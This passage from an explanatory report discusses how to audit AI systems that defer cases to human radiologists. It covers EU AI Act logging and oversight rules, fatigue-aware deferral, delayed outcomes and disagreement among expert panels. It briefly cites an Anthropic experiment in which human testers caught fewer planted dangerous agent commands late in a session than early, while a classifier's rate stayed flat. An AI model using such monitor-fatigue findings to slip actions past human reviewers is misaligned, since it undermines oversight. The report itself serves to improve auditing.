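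The version field matters because software changes quickly. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026, so a later fall in the number of approvals would be weak evidence that users had become more trusting.

### The record-keeping duties of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. According to activemind.legal's *Article 12*, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

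These duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by Annex I.

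Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these logs must include when the system was used, the database it searched, the data that matched and who verified the result. An auditor could use them to trace a wrong match to the person who confirmed it, but not to determine whether that person judged independently or how a human would have judged the cases nobody checked.

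Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override their output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A system with an override button could meet Article 14's override requirement even if a hospital's doctors always used the button in the wrong cases, because the requirement covers only the ability to override.

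None of these minimum requirements includes the machine's unused answers, routing probabilities or a random sample of cases read by both human and machine. A log can therefore meet them without determining the sign of Δ. The general wording of Article 12 could be read to require more, because a policy that sends patients to the worse reader is arguably a risk that logs should help to identify. Data Protection Report notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write technical standards, and that a provider who follows them will be presumed to comply. Those standards would be the natural place to require the missing fields.

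### Readers who get tired

So far we have assumed that the radiologist's accuracy depends only on the scan. If it also falls as the radiologist reads more scans during the day, Δ depends on how many they have already read, and each deferral makes the next one less useful. The clinic can then no longer choose the best reader for each kind of scan separately.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) built a system whose policy takes both the image and the human's workload so far as inputs. The simulated human improves over the first few cases and then declines along an S-shaped curve. In one of their example curves, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks near 100% and falls towards 70%.

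For a session of 100 similar scans, that curve gives a radiologist who reads all of them an average accuracy of about 81%, compared with 82% for the classifier. The radiologist is right on about 93% of the first 41 scans, and their accuracy drops below the classifier's only after that. Deferring those 41 scans to the radiologist and leaving the rest to the classifier gives about 86.5%, better than either reader alone. An auditor who compared only the two averages would wrongly conclude that the clinic should never defer.

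In tests on four image collections, the fatigue-aware system was more accurate than four existing methods at every share of cases left to the machine. The simulated human answers came from the same family of fatigue curves that the system trained on, so the results are evidence that a policy can exploit fatigue of a known shape, but not that radiologists tire in this way. The simulation also allows no recovery within a session, so breaks have no effect.

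In Anthropic's experiment with the planted commands, human testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start.

An audit should compare the AI with radiologists on scans that both have read, using radiologists' readings from ordinary working days. A rested radiologist reading 20 scans in a quiet office will look more accurate than the one who receives the real deferrals. If the audit finds that the system should defer more, auditors should check again after the change, because the extra scans may reduce the radiologists' advantage over the AI that justified deferring more.

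### Late and disputed answers

Some errors take a long time to discover, and some are never discovered. Suppose the clinic orders a CT scan only when a reader reports pneumonia. It then discovers false alarms within days, but discovers a missed pneumonia only if the patient returns. If the classifier misses 30 cases and 10 of those patients return, the log contains only 10 misses. Whichever reader reports "no pneumonia" more often will therefore look better than it is. The clinic can avoid this by following up a random sample of patients regardless of the reader's answer. Six months of logs may also be too short if the condition takes a year to become apparent.

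Experts who supply the true answers may disagree. Park and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Before they settled their differences by discussion, their reviewers reached 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and only 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded appropriately. The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed reported kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. In the safety-routing study, the hindsight baseline's advantage with all 44 models fell from 0.113 to 0.012 when one automated judge was used instead of two combined.

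Random mistakes in the reference answer shrink the measured human advantage but don't change its sign, provided the reference is right more than half the time. On a yes-or-no question, if the reference is wrong with probability e regardless of what the human or the AI answered, a true advantage of Δ is measured as (1 − 2e)·Δ. With e = 0.1, the measured advantage is a fifth smaller than the true one.

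Mistakes by the expert panel are much worse when they favour one reader. Of every 100 bedside films, the radiologist alone is right on 15 and the classifier alone is right on 25. Suppose the panel trained at the same hospital as the radiologist and shares the radiologist's error on 6 of those 25. The audit will then count 21 films for the radiologist and 19 for the classifier, so Δ will be +0.02 instead of −0.10, which reverses the recommendation. The panel should not know which reader gave which answer, although that won't remove errors it shares with one of them. The clinic should keep each expert's verdicts separately, so that an auditor can check whether the sign of Δ depends on which expert is used.
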